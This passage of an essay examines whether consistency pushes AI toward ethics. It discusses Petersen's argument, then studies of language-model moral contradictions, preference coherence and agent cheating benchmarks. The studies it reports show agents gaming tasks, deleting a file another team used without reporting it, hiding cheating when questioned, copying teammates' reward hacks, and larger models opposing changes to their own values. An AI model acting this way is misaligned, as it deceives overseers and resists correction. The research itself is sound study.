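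This is puzzling, because learning seems to require a standard of success. If the machine revises its goal to meet some standard, meeting that standard looks like its real final goal, but without a standard the revision is arbitrary. Petersen (2020) still lists this among the main philosophical problems of teaching values to machines in *Machines learning values*. His 2016 answer is that the standard can be coherence. The machine can make a vague goal more specific by fitting it together with its other goals and beliefs, much as a person who wants to be happy gradually works out what that involves.

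Petersen thinks that this process would lead towards ethics:

1. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its own future selves. Parfit's man does not, since on Monday he arranges an operation that he will try to cancel on Tuesday.
2. Software can split, merge and copy itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a separate successor that pursues the same goal.
3. The machine will see that it is itself a successor of its designers, who made it for a purpose. To learn its own goal, it must take theirs into account.
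4. Its designers' goals are in turn connected with those of other people, and again there is no sharp line.
5. So the machine will look for the goal that coheres best with everyone's goals, which is very close to ethical reasoning.

The early steps are attractive. A machine that wondered why anyone wanted paperclips would soon learn that people use them to hold paper together, and this would count against turning those people into paperclips. The step from learning about other people's goals to adopting them is much less secure. A detective can work out what a burglar wants, and how it fits with his accomplices' plans, without wanting it herself. The absence of sharp lines doesn't help much either, since there is no sharp line between a hill and the valley below it, yet nobody has to treat them as equally high.

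Petersen also cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximize suffering. If such a person can be coherent, a machine that starts with unsettled goals might settle on terrible ones. Which goals it settles on will depend on what it cares about at the start and whose goals it treats as relevant.

Even so, Hare's argument could have the most influence on this kind of machine, because it has no fixed ranking with which to dismiss Ruth's wish to keep her boat. If vividly representing her position gives the machine even a weak preference on her side, it has to reconcile that preference with the rest. Gensler's theorem would then rule out treating her in ways the machine had become unwilling to accept in her place. Neither argument guarantees that the machine will form such a preference, but the preference would have less to outweigh it than in a machine that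 cares only about paperclips.

Petersen put the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He made an exception for goals simple enough to program in full. If engineers could specify a paperclip by its alloy, shape and size, and a machine whose only goal was to make such paperclips could still become superintelligent, he thought that "we would still be in serious trouble".

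## Consistency and conduct in current AI models

Researchers have measured how consistent current AI models are, what they prefer and how often they break rules. Most of this work concerns large language models, programs that learn to continue text from an enormous amount of human writing. Developers then train them further to give answers that people approve of.

Current AI models provide only an indirect test of the arguments of Gensler, Hare and Gewirth, because their training text is full of people condemning hypocrisy, claiming rights and asking each other "how would you like it?" A model that condemns theft may have learned to do so from this text rather than derived it from the logic of "ought" or the nature of agency. If it condones theft, that doesn't refute the logic either. But the measurements do bear on a looser hope behind Kornai's proposal, that consistency, decent values and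 skill at reasoning tend to occur together.

### Contradictions within one ethical theory

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked whether models contradict themselves when the ethical theory stays the same. In one of their four scenarios, a mother dying with dementia wakes every morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child says he is at the grocery store. The others concern a library budget, a choice between two hospital programmes and the dismissal of a remorseful employee. Each scenario had three prompts that appealed to duty, three to consequences and three to character. Every prompt ended with "Is this morally correct?"

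Nokhiz and colleagues gave these 36 prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, three small open-weight models that anyone can download and run. Human annotators and software agents built on Google's Gemini then translated the 108 answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory and permissible. The researchers compared pairs of answers that shared a model, scenario and theory, and counted the pairs that conflicted.

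The highest contradiction rate the paper reports is 78%, from the dementia scenario with duty-based prompts, where seven of the nine pairs conflicted. Duty-based prompts produced no conflicts in two other scenarios. The entries in the paper's tables add up to 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18%. Nine of these came from prompts about duty, seven from prompts about consequences and three from prompts about character.

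Some of the conflicts are doubtful. One of the dementia prompts asks whether lying to the mother is correct, and another asks whether telling her the truth is, so "this" refers to opposite acts. Llama's answers to both were sympathetic to the lie, with reservations. In one answer, the correctness of the choice depends on motives and consequences, and in the other it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect her. Nokhiz and colleagues count these as conflicting because the first describes a fact and the second an obligation. But both could be true, so they aren't inconsistent in the sense used here.

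The study also collected only one answer per prompt from each model, so it can't separate the effect of the wording from the ordinary variation between answers to the same prompt. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that they used few scenarios, that their prompts match the three theories only approximately, and that translation into logic loses nuance. The results are decent evidence that what small models emphasise shifts with the phrasing of a question, but weaker evidence that the models contradict themselves.

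### Hearing the other side

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used far more material, with 2,939 personal conflicts, four models and about 129,000 judgements of who was at fault. Even when the story was unchanged, the models' verdicts varied between 4% and 13% of the time. Small edits to the wording changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range, while telling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%.

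This isn't always a failure of universalizability, even though the people in the story did the same things in both versions. A listener may reasonably believe "I shouted at her" more readily than "he shouted at me", because people seldom invent their own faults. Other changes are harder to excuse. In one case, the researchers replaced the narrator's closing question about whether he was to blame with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong. Three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

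A test in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) comes closer to swapping roles. It gives a model each side's account of the same conflict and measures how often the model supports whoever is speaking. Suppose Owen describes locking Ruth in her house, and the model replies that he did nothing wrong. Ruth then describes the same event, and the model replies that Owen wronged her. The researchers' starting model sided with both narrators 45.3% of the time.

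They then trained the model to argue about moral questions, using rewards it generated itself. After training, reversing the order of the options changed 6.6% of its verdicts in ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%. But the trained model still sided with both narrators 44.0% of the time.

The researchers got better results by putting four worked examples in the prompt, without further training the original model. When they chose the examples for the purpose, the order of the options changed 2.1% of verdicts, and the model sided with both narrators 26.8% of the time. With random examples, these figures were 4.3% and 48.8%. Almost any examples therefore made the model less sensitive to order, but only targeted examples made it more impartial.

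*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) told two models, GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick, to imagine being one party or the other in a dilemma. Their judgements shifted with the role, in line with the researchers' hypothesis that a model would blame the opposing party. This is weaker evidence of partiality because the instructions asked the models to play a part, and defending one side in a role is not the same as judging the case unfairly.

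None of these studies tests the golden rule theorem, because they cover only a model's judgments of other people's disputes. A closer test would have a model sell a car with failing brakes to another agent, as Victor did, and later make it the buyer in an otherwise identical sale. The model would violate the theorem if it concealed the fault as seller but objected to the concealment as buyer. However, developers train many models to be agreeable, and a model that never objected as buyer would pass even if it had concealed the fault as seller.

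### Coherent preferences and unequal lives

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies preferences rather than moral verdicts. It defines preferences as coherent if they are complete and transitive, as the paperclip machine's ranking is.

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them, answering only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, so a model that always picked the first option would come out as indifferent. This gave them the probability that a model would choose one outcome over another.

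They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. In their method, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for unsteady answers. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. For example, if x scores 1, y scores 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A model's preferences are close to coherent if one set of scores predicts its choices well, including choices not used to calculate the scores.

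Larger models did better on every measure. They expressed firmer preferences, and the scores predicted their choices more accurately. They also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle.

Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. They didn't ask the model for these exchange rates directly. They offered it choices between different numbers of lives and derived the rates from curves fitted for each country. They note that the same model may deny favouring any country's people if someone asks it outright.

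A ranking of this kind can be as free of cycles as the paperclip machine's. Gensler's broader sense of consistency is harder to satisfy, because "Japan" is a proper name, and anyone who turned the ranking into a moral judgement would have to find a universal property that makes Japanese lives count for more. But the coherence tests did not include universalizability, so a set of preferences can pass them without it.

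Some values improved with scale. Larger models were generally more strongly opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, though there were exceptions. They were also more opposed to having their own values changed, which is less reassuring. Neither trend shows that coherence caused the change in values, since larger models differ from smaller ones in many other ways, including their training. The preferences of different models also grew more alike with scale, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models learn from overlapping text. If so, the models could have converged without reasoning their way to the same preferences.

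### From preferences to behaviour

A coherent ranking matters less if the model doesn't act on it. Mazeika and colleagues found some sign that models do act on their rankings. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-scored option more than 60% of the time.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried a harder test. They first repeated the earlier method on seven newer models and again found coherent preferences, with the scores predicting 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

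The promise made no detectable difference, and judges who could not see it preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time. The models could write better, because a plain instruction to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. They also took the sponsor into account, since their work got worse when the money would go to something generally harmful. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence of goals that drive behaviour elsewhere. However, the test covers only writing quality, and a person who prefers one charity to another might not write a better essay for it either.

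Two other studies suggest that the results depend on how researchers ask about preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose between actions with uncertain results. Preferences inferred from those choices described later actions much better than the preferences the models stated. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models estimate numbers on a customer's behalf, such as how much the customer would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel. No single utility function fitted the estimates, and the inconsistencies were large. This doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues, who asked models for their own preferences and only for a choice between two options, but it does mean that a model can look coherent in one format and incoherent in another.

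### Proof and cheating

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model, Claude, and it takes up 17 million lines in the proof assistant Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted every step. Cornelißen (2026) observed in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* that nobody had yet understood the proof.

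If skill at deduction led to good conduct, models from the same period should behave well. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table gives some of the results.

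| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

AI can now produce proofs of the highest difficulty, but agents from the leading developers, including the one whose model helped find this proof, still sometimes break the rules of simple tasks. So a developer's success at proof doesn't guarantee that its models never cheat. The comparison doesn't show that skill at proof is unrelated to following rules, because the tracker doesn't measure skill at proof, and the proof came from a single project that a mathematician guided.

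The table could even support Kornai, since the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make some of the most capable models. But those companies may simply train harder against cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempts to cheat in all five frontier models it tested for hacking skill. According to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, the rates ran from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and the institute thought they depended largely on training methods, not only on capability.

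The rates also depend on how other agents behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time once they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A model's low score on the tracker therefore may not hold under other conditions.

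Writing a correct proof doesn't show that a model reasons consistently. The proof checker Lean rejects any proof with a gap, so a careless model can produce a flawless one if it gets enough attempts. No similar check applies to what an agent does with another team's files.

Cheating need not involve inconsistency. An agent that aims only at a high score, and tampers with the scoring program to get one, has chosen an effective means to its end. It violates Gensler's requirement of conscientiousness only if it also believes that it ought not to tamper, and the tracker records agents' actions but not their beliefs about them. Asking the models might not settle the matter, since the institute found that they did not always admit to cheating when researchers questioned them. A better experiment would compare a model's verdicts on other agents' cheating with its own conduct, train it to make the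 two agree, and then test whether it had stopped cheating or had instead stopped objecting when other agents cheat.
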